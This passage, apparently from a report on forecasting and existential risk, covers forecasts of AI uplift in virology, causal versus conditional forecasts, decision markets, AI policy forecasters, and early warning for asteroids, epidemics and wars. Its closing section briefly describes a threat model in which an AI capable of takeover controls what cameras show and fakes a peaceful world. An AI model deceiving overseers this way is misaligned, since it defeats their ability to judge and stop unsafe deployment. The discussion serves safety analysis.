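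An experiment soon tested part of the reasoning behind these numbers. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates the use of AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025, including some models with their biological safeguards removed. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

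In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks. The table compares their median forecasts with the results.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
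| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. Only about five people succeeded in the group without the models and four in the group with them, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. It also can't show how much newer models would help. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, although the groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

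The forecasters expected AI to pass a virology test later than it did, and they then overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. These errors would have misled in opposite directions a policy adviser who relied on the forecasts.

Before learning the result, the median participant gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. This was the same as the overall estimate in the earlier study, although AI had by then passed the test that was supposed to raise the estimate to 1.5%. The two surveys had different participants, who may have disagreed about how much the test mattered. Or people may be poor at predicting how they will react to new evidence, which would make such "if" forecasts less useful.

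Three months later, 65 of the 77 participants answered again after seeing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. They gave a higher median estimate, 0.7%, for the case where a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without.

### Why a helpful policy can look harmful

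Active Site chose at random who could use language models, so any difference between the groups that wasn't due to chance must have come from the models. But governments don't choose policies at random. They tend to close borders when an outbreak already looks bad, and they are more likely to restrict AI after a frightening accident. A forecaster who learns that a government has adopted a policy therefore also learns something about the circumstances.

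An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI systems are hard to control, which makes the world dangerous, and an 80% chance that the world is calm. Governments can see warning signs, so they are much more likely to pause AI training in a dangerous world. A pause cuts the risk of disaster by 40% in either world.

| World | Probability | Chance of a pause | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause |
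|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 20% | 60% | 6% | 10% |
| Calm | 80% | 10% | 0.6% | 1% |

The chance of a pause is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%, and 60% of all pauses happen in the dangerous world. The conditional forecast of disaster given a pause is therefore

0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 0.6% = 3.8%.

Only 10% of the cases without a pause are in the dangerous world, so the conditional forecast without one is

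0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9%.

A minister who compared these figures might conclude that pausing doubles the risk, although it helps in both worlds.

The minister needs causal forecasts, which assume that the decision doesn't change how likely the world is to be dangerous. Statisticians write the causal probability as P(disaster | do(pause)), where "do" means that someone imposes the pause instead of merely observing it. Here the calculation uses the original probabilities of the two worlds:

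- with a pause, 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 0.6% = 1.7%
- without a pause, 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%.

A weaker effect can also make the forecasts misleading. If governments paused in 10% of calm worlds and about 23% of dangerous ones, the conditional forecasts would be equal and the pause would look useless.

A more accurate forecaster wouldn't solve this problem. The answers of 3.8% and 1.9% are correct conditional forecasts, and a proper scoring rule would reward a forecaster for giving them, so even a forecaster with a perfect record could mislead the minister.

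The nuclear study avoided this problem in its questions about policies, at least in principle. Williams and colleagues told participants to consider only what a policy would cause. For a treaty between the United States and Russia, participants were to count any reduction in weapons it would cause, but not any improvement in relations it might reveal. The study's questions about other events had no such rule. For example, the median expert would roughly double their estimate of the risk if China invaded Taiwan, but part of that increase might reflect what the invasion revealed about the world. The estimate can help people decide how worried to be after an invasion, but it doesn't show how much preventing one would reduce the risk.

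### Telling an AI forecaster to estimate effects

The nuclear study paid its participants about $80,000 in total and collected forecasts over several months. An AI forecaster would be a cheaper and faster substitute only if it could reliably estimate policies' effects.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* shows that forecasts don't always show which policies would lower the risk. The company used Claude Opus 5 to estimate the chance that AI would cause more than $1 billion in damage, with and without a US law pausing the training of the most advanced models before the end of 2026. The forecast was 62% with the law and 8% without it. According to the model's explanation, such a law had only a 1.5% chance of passing and would almost certainly follow a shock, so its passage would be strong evidence of a disaster. The reasoning was sensible, but a legislator who saw only the two numbers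 would probably vote against the pause.

FutureSearch sells software meant to avoid this mistake. The user describes a decision and the options, such as giving an organisation nothing, $100 or $1,000. The software prompts an AI forecaster to imagine advising the decision-maker in person and to forecast the outcome of each option separately. The forecaster must account for other people's reactions, since a public grant might encourage other donors to give or lead them to spend their money elsewhere.

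According to the company, the method requires four conditions:

- a specific person makes the decision
- that person supplies the relevant background
- the decision is coming soon
- the decision is hard to reverse.

A delay gives the forecaster more reason to think about what might happen before the decision, which brings back the original problem. If the decision is easy to reverse, the forecaster also has to consider the chance that someone will reverse it.

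Grants often meet all four conditions, but national policies usually don't. A pause in AI training would need the agreement of many legislators, might take months to pass and could be repealed later. FutureSearch says it did not fix its own example of the pause. Spending on a crisis network falls in between. A foundation could ask how much its $500 million would raise the chance of adoption, since it controls whether to spend the money. But the network's effect on the risk of nuclear war would still depend on the choices of many governments over two decades.

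The evidence that the method works comes from FutureSearch itself, which judged from the forecaster's reasoning that it seemed to advise about as well as an excellent human forecaster. The underlying system has a record on ordinary questions, but that doesn't show that it estimates effects accurately. The added instructions might change how it explains an answer without making the answer more accurate. Testing the accuracy of its estimated effects requires cases in which someone knows what would have happened under each option.

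### Testing causal forecasts in a game

A computer game can provide such cases, because researchers can save it, change one thing and play on from the same point. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) does this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. A language model reads a report on the first 60 turns, then forecasts what will happen over the next 30 to 210 turns, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities.

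To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game and change the copy. In their pilot tests, they either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. They told the models about the change and scored the forecasts against what happened in the altered game. Causal questions therefore have a clear right answer, which they lack in real history.

Nine language models made forecasts with and without being told about the change. Each model's forecasts were, on average, closer to the outcome in the altered game when it was told. The improvements were small, from 0.029 to 0.057 for the new government and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

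A separate run with Claude Opus 4.5 was less encouraging. The model had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added an "if" clause that changed nothing. When they asked about the new government, its score was 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues concluded that the model was reacting to the change itself and not just to the wording, but that reaction isn't useful for judging policies if it makes the forecasts worse.

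The models' forecasts were also inaccurate when the game was left unchanged. The nine models' average Brier score rose from 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for forecasts 210 turns ahead, slightly worse than always answering 50%. They were particularly bad at predicting setbacks. In the most distant forecasts of a civilisation's treasury, outcomes that the models gave a 10% chance of falling below a certain level did so about half the time. A policy adviser with the same weakness would badly underestimate how often plans fail.

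The researchers describe the causal tests as demonstrations and acknowledge that Freeciv's fixed rules and simple computer opponents are a poor imitation of real politics. Still, the design could test whether a model can distinguish the effect of a government from the strength of the civilisations that adopt it, an important question that the pilots did not answer. In ordinary games, civilisations that become republics may already be the strongest, so republics might do well even if the form of government makes no difference. Researchers could have a model forecast how a civilisation will do if it becomes a republic on its own, and how it will do if someone changes its government. A model that distinguishes the two cases should give different forecasts. The benchmark allows both kinds of question, but its first release included data only for imposed changes.

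### Forty policies with known effects

Past policies are more realistic than a game, and careful studies have already measured the effects of some of them. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) collected 40 examples from economics and social science, including minimum wages, class sizes and gun laws. Each came from research designed to isolate the policy's effect, such as a randomised trial or a comparison with similar places that didn't adopt it. Four language models answered a question about each example ten times with each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials.

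The models were right 79.6% of the time, but this figure is misleading because 14 of the 40 policies only required a yes or no answer about a suggested effect. The models scored 98.7% on those, but the correct answer was always "no", so answering "no" every time would have scored 100%. The other 26 policies are more informative, as the task was to determine whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or stayed about the same without the policy. The models were right 69.3% of the time on these, compared with 33% for random guessing.

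Accuracy on these 26 policies varied greatly with the model and the wording of the prompt. GPT-5.2 was right 94.3% of the time, compared with 61.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 51.7% for GPT-4.1. Across the models, accuracy was 72% with a plain question and 93% or 94% when the prompt asked them to work through causes and possible confounding factors. Telling the model that it was an experienced econometrician lowered accuracy to 53.3%, mostly because it then answered too often that a policy had no effect.

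Accuracy fell furthest, to 34.2% (about the same as guessing), when the prompt mentioned that some analysts believed the policy had made no difference. Officials seeking policy advice often include the views of colleagues or lobbyists in their questions. An official who wanted a policy to look useless might get that answer just by mentioning that other people thought it was.

He argued that models struggle when the truth is counter-intuitive. In one Israeli experiment, for example, daycare centres began fining parents who arrived late, and more parents arrived late. The models got this right only 39% of the time, although the study is famous. But on the 26 harder questions, they were about equally accurate for counter-intuitive results (69%) and obvious ones (68.2%). His main evidence is that reasoning step by step helped the models about half as much when the result was counter-intuitive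 (a gain of 13.8 percentage points) as when it was obvious (26.7).

These results are weak evidence of whether models can predict the effects of new policies. The researcher deliberately chose prominent studies that were probably in the models' training data, so a model could sometimes repeat a finding instead of predicting it. The models also had to predict only the direction of each effect, while a government would need to know its size. Some of the answers counted as correct are disputed, including the finding that laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns increase violent crime.

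A fairer test would be to have models predict the results of randomised trials before anyone knows them, as people did for the Active Site trial. Each trial would measure a causal effect, and the result couldn't have been available to the model beforehand. A model that did well on hundreds of such trials would deserve much more trust on policy questions.

### Why decision markets have the same problem

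Some economists hope that decision markets could compare policies without relying on any one adviser. In these markets, people trade contracts on what will happen under each option. Suppose one contract pays $1 if an AI disaster happens after a pause in AI development, and another pays $1 if a disaster happens without a pause. Once the government decides whether to pause, the market cancels and refunds all trades in the contract for the option it didn't choose.

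Traders therefore care only about cases in which their contract stands. In the invented example, the pause contract is worth 3.8 cents and the no-pause contract is worth 1.9 cents, because pauses happen mostly in the dangerous world. A trader might know that pausing reduces the risk to 1.7%, but if she sold the pause contract for 1.7 cents, she would lose about 2.2 cents on average each time the trade stood. Traders seeking profit keep the prices at the conditional forecasts, and a government that chose the policy with the lower price would refuse to pause.

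Requiring the government to follow the prices doesn't fully solve this. News of an accident before the deadline could make AI look more dangerous and change which option the market favours. Someone trading before the news would have to consider that a pause might happen only because of an accident.

FutureSearch cites a 2022 essay by the blogger Dynomight that lists several partial remedies, including controlling for the circumstances. A market could have separate questions for a pause in a dangerous world and a pause in a calm one, and in the invented example this would give the right answer in both. But somebody has to identify what makes the world dangerous and find a way to measure it before the decision, and any important factor they miss can still distort the prices.

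Another remedy is to wait for a natural experiment, in which something unrelated to the danger determines the decision. For example, a pause might fail by one vote in one place because a legislator was ill. Researchers could then compare what happened there with what happened in a similar place where the pause passed. But such accidents are rare, and a government facing an urgent decision can't wait for one.

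### What a lottery would fix

Choosing at random breaks the link between the decision and the circumstances. Suppose a government commits to using a lottery in one case out of 20 to decide whether to pause, and the market refunds all trades in the other 19. The lottery is equally likely to choose a pause in either world, so the dangerous world makes up 20% of the lottery cases with a pause and 20% of those without one. The contracts are then worth 1.7 cents with a pause and 2.8 cents without one, and these prices are the causal forecasts. The government can use them to make its own decision in the other 19 cases.

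The same idea could help someone using a pure predictor. The user could ask what will happen after a fair lottery makes a government pause, rather than what will happen after a government pauses. The pause itself would then not be a sign of danger, though the prediction might still depend on what kind of government would hold such a lottery.

Using a lottery in a decision market has drawbacks. The government must sometimes carry out the option it believes is worse, or traders won't believe the lottery is real. If the market refunds 95% of trades, traders also have little reason to spend money researching the question. And few people would accept a lottery that might decide whether to allow a dangerous AI system or sign a nuclear treaty.

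Randomising also changes only the question traders answer, and they may still have no idea how much a pause would help. They could eventually learn from outcomes, but they would need about 5,500 lotteries to distinguish a risk of 1.7% from one of 2.8% by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power), and a decision about AI training might happen only once.

Lotteries are much more practical for small decisions that people make often. A foundation could fund some of its borderline applications at random, then compare what the successful and unsuccessful applicants achieved. A regulator could choose at random which DNA companies to warn about their screening, then send all of them suspicious test orders and count how many each group filled. Human and AI forecasters could predict the results beforehand and build a record on causal questions within a year or two. That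 record would help governments decide which estimates of a crisis network's effect on nuclear war to trust more, although it would not reveal the true effect.

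## Can predictive models give early warning of pandemics, wars and asteroid impacts?

Predictive models already warn governments of asteroid impacts and, less reliably, of epidemics and wars. A warning is useful if it comes early enough for a government to investigate or prepare, even if the government doesn't know exactly how much each of its options would help. But almost all the disasters these models warn about are far too small to threaten humanity's survival, so a good record on them doesn't show that the models reduce existential risk.

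### From signal to response

Most warning systems work in five steps. Instruments or people pick up a signal, such as a moving dot in a telescope image or traces of a virus in sewage. A model turns the signal into a probability, and the system raises an alarm if that probability passes a threshold. People then check the alarm and respond to it. The lead time, which runs from the alarm to the harm, has to cover these last two steps. If a new virus will fill a city's hospitals 20 days after the alarm, and it takes 5 days to confirm the virus and then 30 to add beds, the alarm comes 15 days too late.

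Detecting something already under way is usually easier than forecasting something that hasn't begun. An outbreak has already infected people, so more tests or better instruments will tend to find it sooner. A war that hasn't started may depend on a decision that no leader has yet made, which no instrument can observe. Asteroid impacts also lie in the future, but they are more like outbreaks because the asteroid already exists. It follows well-understood laws of motion, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from imprecise measurements.

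### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an event has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in a given country in a given month. A detector catches 90% of these events and raises a false alarm in 1% of months without an event. Over 100,000 country-months, there will be about 100 events, and the detector will catch about 90 of them. It will also raise about 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 country-months, so only about 8% of its alarms (90 of 1,089) will be correct.

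Making the detector more sensitive barely helps. Even if it caught every event, only 9% of its alarms would be correct. Halving the false alarm rate instead would raise that share to 15%.

A second check helps much more. Suppose an analyst examines each alarm, confirming 90% of the real ones and wrongly confirming 5% of the false ones. That leaves 81 real alarms and about 50 false ones, so 62% of the confirmed alarms are right. The check takes little work because the analyst examines only 1,089 cases instead of 100,000, but the two stages together miss 19 events instead of 10. The check also needs different evidence from the detector's. If the analyst relied on the same mistaken news reports as the detector and wrongly confirmed half of the false alarms, only 14% of the confirmed alarms would be right.

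*The Currents of Conflict* (2025) presents a model that forecasts armed conflict up to 36 months ahead from past patterns of violence. Given one case with violence and one without, the model assigns the higher risk to the violent one 93% of the time. But its average precision is 0.27, so only about a quarter of its alarms are correct, averaged across alarm thresholds.

### Where to set the threshold

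A mostly wrong alarm can still be worth acting on. If a disaster would cost *L*, and a response costing *C* would prevent a share *e* of that loss, the response is worthwhile when the probability *p* of the disaster satisfies

*p* > *C* ÷ (*e* × *L*).

Suppose an epidemic would cost $1 billion, and spending $1 million on extra tests and hospital supplies would prevent a fifth of the damage. The threshold for responding is then a 0.5% chance that the epidemic is real, which an alarm that is right 8% of the time easily passes. The government would respond about 12 times for each real epidemic it caught, spending $12 million to save $200 million. If it could prevent the same fifth only by closing the border, at a cost of $100 million, the threshold would be 50%, and a closure would be justified only once the analyst had confirmed the alarm.

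For a disaster that could end humanity, *L* is so large that almost any probability justifies an expensive response under the formula. This rule is hard to apply when forecasters can't reliably tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% one. Some AI forecasters aren't designed for such small probabilities. Murphy's system never gives a probability below 5%, so it would always set off an alarm with a 0.5% threshold.

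False alarms also weaken later responses. If tired officials achieved only half the benefits of the $1 million programme at full cost, the threshold for acting would double to 1%. Correct alarms can also look false when people act on them. If 8 out of 100 alarms would have been followed by a war, and diplomats prevent four of those wars, only 4% of the alarms will appear to have been right.

The three fields differ in almost everything that determines whether a warning is useful.

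| | Asteroid impacts | Epidemics | Wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Telescope measurements and known laws of motion | Test results, sewage samples, hospital records and news | Past deaths, news, and economic and political indicators |
| Lead time | Years or decades for objects found early | Usually days or weeks | Months for continuing wars, often little for new ones |
| Record | Precise orbits once astronomers have enough measurements | Good at finding known diseases, weaker at timing their peaks | Fairly good at locating continuing wars, poor at predicting new ones |
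| Response | Deflection or evacuation | Testing, isolation, protective equipment and vaccines | Diplomacy, peacekeeping and aid |

### The asteroid that might have hit in 2032

Three automatic systems use orbit models to check newly found asteroids for possible impacts: NASA's Sentry, the European Space Agency's Aegis and NEODyS in Italy. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) is NASA's review of the systems' most serious case in twenty years.

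A telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after the asteroid had passed the Earth. Three impact-monitoring systems soon gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. Further measurements usually make such warnings disappear, but this time the probability rose at first. It reached 1% in late January 2025 and peaked at 3.1% in NASA's calculation on 18 February, then fell to 0.004% by 24 February.

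The estimate rose and then fell sharply because better measurements narrowed the asteroid's possible positions. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide. If the possible positions were spread evenly along a line 1.3 million kilometres long that crossed the Earth, the chance of a hit would be 1%. If new measurements shortened the line to 430,000 kilometres and it still crossed the Earth, the chance would be 3%. Once the line no longer reached the Earth, the chance would be close to zero. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* likewise attributes the real rise to a growing share of possible orbits that led to an impact.

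In slides for a meeting on 4 February, the International Asteroid Warning Network predicted that the estimate would probably fall below 0.1% but could exceed 20% in the worst case (IAWN, 2025). These predictions are compatible, because if an estimate of 2% could end only at zero or 20%, it would have a one-in-ten chance of ending at 20%.

When the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth passed 1%, this triggered formal notices to American agencies and, through the United Nations, to its member states. An international group of space agencies also recommends planning a mission when an asteroid wider than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth within 50 years. 2024 YR4 probably met those conditions, but the group decided to wait. Telescopes could follow the asteroid until April or May, so astronomers could keep checking it cheaply for weeks and lose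 little of the time available for an expensive response.

Astronomers had missed a chance to settle the question sooner. Radar can measure an asteroid's orbit very precisely, but only while the asteroid is nearby. The one suitable radar, at Goldstone in California, could have observed 2024 YR4 until 29 December at the latest, before NASA had confirmed that the asteroid deserved attention. Lance Benner, a radar astronomer, told Borzych that the Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, would probably have ruled out the impact early on. NASA's infrared telescope in Hawaii could have observed the asteroid until 2 January, but its astronomers hadn't heard about it.

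NASA has since tested automatic alerts for such teams, though sending them earlier means more false alarms. NASA also expects two new observatories to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current telescopes do. Asteroids now reach the first warning level on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10, two or three times a year. If warnings also increased tenfold, there would be one about every two weeks.

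Asteroid response systems are less developed than warning systems. NASA engineers calculated that a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could have reached 2024 YR4 in February 2027, but Brent Barbee, who led the analysis, said nobody could currently prepare such a mission in time. In Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses* (2025), planetary scientist Patrick Michel called a mission to deflect or destroy the asteroid "not infeasible", but said it would have left no room for error.

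Astronomers kept observing asteroid 2024 YR4 after they had ruled out an impact on Earth. By June 2025, it had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope later ruled that out too (*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, 2026). Andy Rivkin, who led the observations, told Scientific American that the asteroid was almost certainly the faintest object anyone had observed in the solar system (*Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*).

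2024 YR4 is about 60 metres wide, enough to devastate a city. An asteroid would probably have to be several kilometres wide to endanger civilisation everywhere, and astronomers have already found most of those that come near the Earth. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the existential risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million over the next century, so even a perfect warning system could reduce existential risk only slightly. Finding a large asteroid that will miss lowers the estimated risk, but the search prevents a catastrophe only if astronomers find an object that will hit and someone deflects it.

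The best argument for watching large asteroids is that a warning could come early enough to act on. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) notes that in 2004 the much larger asteroid Apophis briefly had almost a 3% chance of an impact 25 years later. A few decades of warning would give engineers time to build a deflection mission, and to try again if the first one failed.

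### Outbreaks in the news and in the sewers

Software has scanned the news for outbreaks for many years. On 30 December 2019, HealthMap, an automated service at Boston Children's Hospital, flagged a report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. ProMED, a warning network with human editors, sent an alert about half an hour later. HealthMap had rated the report only three out of five for importance, so its alert didn't make clear how serious the news was. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency a month later, and faster scanning could have saved very little of that time.

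Sewage can reveal infections before people see a doctor, and even when they never feel ill. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage although doctors had reported no cases of paralysis, and the government offered booster vaccines to the city's children aged one to nine. In New York State that summer, laboratories found the virus in sewage only after doctors had diagnosed polio in a paralysed patient. Health workers had collected the samples weeks earlier to monitor COVID-19, and the samples could have provided a warning if anyone had tested them for polio.

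Metagenomic monitoring does not require choosing a virus in advance. A laboratory reads all kinds of genetic material in a sample, and software searches for sequences that look dangerous or are becoming more common. This could catch a new virus that spreads widely before causing obvious illness. The main difficulty is that such a virus would at first make up a tiny share of the material.

Suppose a new virus contributes one in ten million of the sequences in a sample when 1% of a city has been infected, and a laboratory needs to find 100 sequences from the virus to be confident it is there. The laboratory must then read a billion sequences per sample. To detect the virus when only 0.1% of the city has been infected, it must read ten billion. If infections double every three days, they grow tenfold in about ten days, so each tenfold increase in sequencing brings the alarm forward by only about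 ten days.

The cost rises much faster than the warning time. If reading a billion sequences cost $1,000, reading that many from each of 20 cities every week would cost about $1 million a year. Ten extra days of warning would raise that to $10 million, and 20 extra days to $100 million. It may be better to spend the money on getting results faster. A laboratory that returned results in two days instead of nine would gain a week without reading more sequences. Each ten days gained would mean a tenth as many infections when the response began.

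Once officials have found an outbreak, they need to know how it will grow. The World Health Organization opened a centre for epidemic intelligence in Berlin in 2021, and the United States opened its Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics in 2022. Even for familiar diseases, the timing of outbreaks is hard to predict. In the 2023–24 FluSight Challenge, Metaculus found that its combined forecast put the peak of the flu season too late, and came close to the right date only after the peak had passed. Giving more weight to forecasters with better records tended to improve forecasts of the peak's timing and height. The forecasters could learn from many past flu seasons, but they would have no such record for a new pathogen.

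Surveillance for pandemics could probably reduce existential risk more than surveillance for asteroids, because pandemics pose a larger risk. Forethought argues that AI-assisted surveillance could detect a threatening virus early enough to contain it. But containment also requires protective equipment, tests and isolation facilities. If someone deliberately started outbreaks in many places, containment might fail even after immediate detection.

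How much surveillance would reduce extinction risk depends on how likely engineered pathogens are to cause extinction, which biorisk experts and superforecasters still disagree about. If surveillance prevented a tenth of that risk, it would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points on the experts' estimate and 0.001 points on the superforecasters'. A health ministry might reasonably pay for it on either estimate because it would also help against ordinary pandemics, but the choice would be much harder for a foundation concerned only with extinction.

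### Forecasting wars that have not begun

The best-known public system for forecasting armed conflict is the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo and Uppsala University. Every month it forecasts deaths up to three years ahead, using past violence, economic conditions, climate, geography and political institutions. For 2026, it predicted about 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and Palestine, and 4,300 in Sudan.

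PRIO (2025) reported that VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. Wars often last for years, so someone who repeated the previous year's list might also have done well, but PRIO didn't make that comparison in its announcement. The forecasts also tend to be conservative. The forecast for Ukraine was less than half the 59,600 deaths recorded there in the first ten months of 2025, although the model accounted for the possibility that the war would end.

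New wars are much harder to predict. In an earlier competition, VIEWS researchers asked teams to forecast changes in the number of deaths. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the models did worse than a rule that always predicted no change, and that even very sophisticated ones tended to miss outbreaks in peaceful places. Countries had no recorded battle deaths in 87% of months. On a finer map, with squares about 55 kilometres wide at the equator, the figure was 99%. A model can therefore look accurate by predicting peace almost everywhere, but such forecasts are useless as warnings.

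Forecasting the average number of deaths can also hide the danger. A 60% chance of two deaths and a 1% chance of 120 deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but only the second suggests that a war may be about to start. Hegre and colleagues asked the 13 teams in their next competition to estimate how likely each possible death toll was. A government could then set an alarm for, for example, any country with more than a 1% chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a month.

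These problems persist in more recent work. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) notes that VIEWS still has difficulty predicting when conflicts will start, escalate or end. Indicators such as poverty change slowly, so they can show which countries are at risk but are of little use for predicting when violence will break out. *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025) reports that one prominent method detects well under half of conflicts, and that its overall score mostly reflects how rare conflict is.

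Much of these systems' accuracy may come from data on past violence. The model in *The Currents of Conflict* used only that data, yet it was only slightly less accurate than the best version of VIEWS over 36 months and was more accurate over the first three months. A model that relies on past violence has little data to use for a country that has been peaceful for decades. Christopher Rauh, an economist at the University of Cambridge, and his colleagues use newspaper text to look for rising tension in such countries.

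There may be only a short period in which a warning is both early enough and accurate enough. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) tested forecasts six months ahead because three months might be too short for a warning system and twelve months was probably too long to predict reliably how fighting would change.

PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) describes a grant of $700,000 over 30 months, a modest sum by government standards, to help extend VIEWS to forecasts of how many people will need aid. The British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS, but they rarely tell its researchers how, so it is unclear which decisions it has changed. A project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization may provide clearer evidence, because it aims to build the forecasts into the rules for releasing money before a food crisis. Officials would agree on the alarm threshold in advance.

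An existential catastrophe would more likely come from a nuclear war between major powers than from the civil wars that make up most of the data. The teams in the VIEWS competition trained their models on data from 1990 onwards, a period with no nuclear attacks and no direct war between the United States, Russia and China. Current models are also of little use for predicting which wars will become enormous. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) simulated civil wars that might begin in the United States, China, India or Nigeria, and others that were already under way in 2008. Its simulations of the ongoing wars ranged from little change to dramatic escalation.

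Conflict warning could still reduce existential risk indirectly. Forethought suggests that food shortages may make war more likely, and that war may make an existential catastrophe more likely, so preventing hunger could also reduce the other two risks. But the effect gets smaller at each step. If a programme cut the risk of regional wars by 10%, and 5% of the risk of great-power war came from regional wars that spread, the programme would cut the risk of great-power war by about 0.5%. Such a cheap programme might still be worthwhile, but no existing study could detect an effect that small. Warning of a nuclear attack that has already been launched is a separate problem, in which leaders have minutes to respond.

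### Small teams that watch everything

Some dangers don't fit any established warning system or involve several fields at once. Sentinel, a small team of forecasters, publishes a weekly summary of events that might lead to a global catastrophe. In one issue from summer 2026, it gave a 53% chance of a new ceasefire between Iran and the United States before September, with a range of 21% to 70%. It also forecast oil prices and attacks on ships, and considered whether the US president would issue an order on the security risks of open-source AI.

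Iran was not among the ten countries with the highest VIEWS forecasts for 2026, which may not have been a mistake, since the list ranked countries by expected battle deaths. But a team of people can start asking about a crisis the day it appears, without waiting for a new data series or model. The wide range in the ceasefire forecast is also useful. An aid agency that planned to act at 50% would learn that the central estimate was barely high enough and that the true chance might be much lower.

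A small team could also provide the second check on an automatic system. Suppose software scans 100,000 reports a week, ten of which matter. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms. Five people couldn't read all 100,000 reports, but they could look briefly at the flagged ones, about 200 each. AI forecasters could do some of this checking too, provided they don't make the same mistakes as the software.

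A forecasting team like Sentinel may have only a small effect on existential risk, because most of what it can forecast is ordinary news, and skill at that may not help it recognise the first signs of an engineered pandemic. A weekly summary is also too slow for an emergency that develops in hours. Sentinel's best chance of reducing the risk is probably to notice something strange early and alert an organisation with better data and the power to act.

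### Tools for asking better questions

The designers of a warning system have to know what to look for, which is simple for asteroids but much harder for a danger that has never occurred. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes three tools that could help, and its authors think developers could build basic versions of all three with current AI.

The first would make forecasts as easy to get as search results. A user might ask how good British AI will be in two years. The software would turn this into several measurable questions, forecast each one, and explain how the answers might differ from what the user had in mind. It could also warn users about subjects it had forecast poorly in the past.

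The second would automate scenario planning. Language models would play governments, companies and other actors, while another model, the "game master", judged the results of their decisions. The software would run the scenario hundreds of times, then report the main turning points and any unlikely but disastrous outcomes. Forethought acknowledges that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and that a biased game master would distort the rest of the scenario. More runs wouldn't correct the bias. If 40 out of 500 simulations ended in war, the real risk might still be ten times higher or lower than 8%.

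The third would investigate the present, using open-source intelligence (publicly available information such as financial records and past statements) to suggest why a government or company had done something. Its users might notice a secret weapons programme or a reckless AI project sooner. But the most important facts are often private, and organisations that knew about the tool would choose more carefully what to reveal. The software could also easily produce several convincing explanations without identifying the true one.

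Forethought's argument that predictive models could affect existential risk is mostly about AI. Forethought thinks people understand very little about where AI development is heading, which makes serious mistakes more likely. It is also concerned about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control of their institutions to AI systems. No single event would give clear warning of this, so a tool that helped people choose what to measure might be more valuable than a more accurate forecast of something they already track.

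The richest users might be able to buy the best foresight and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Forethought guesses that the benefits would outweigh this risk, especially if many people had access, but says this judgement may need revisiting. Organisations would also have to adopt the tools, and someone inside each one would have to risk their reputation on them.

A reader with experience in scenario planning raised a different objection in a comment on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*. The reader argued that the main benefit of such planning often comes from getting the right people to spend time thinking about the future together, and that few people may read the resulting report. If officials left this work to software, they might lose the skill and consider only the options it produced. They could limit this risk by writing their own scenarios first, then using the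 software to look for dangers they had missed.

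## Could a prediction stop a dangerous AI system from being deployed?

Before releasing a new AI system, developers could use a predictor to forecast what the world will look like afterwards, and cancel the release if the forecast is catastrophic. Hubinger and colleagues proposed this in 2023 for a pure predictor. Until one exists, developers must rely on weaker methods, such as testing a system before release, estimating how often it will misbehave, and filtering its actions one at a time. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a planned release because of test results.

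### The argument from visible ruin

Hubinger and colleagues assume that a predictor can accurately forecast what cameras around the world will record after the system's release. They also suppose that an AI capable of taking over might control what the cameras show, so even an accurate forecast of footage showing busy, peaceful cities might not reflect the cities' real condition. Footage of ruin would probably be real, because they assume that an AI that had taken over would have no reason to make a healthy world look ruined. For such a forecast to stop the deployment, the developers must believe the warning and cancel the release.

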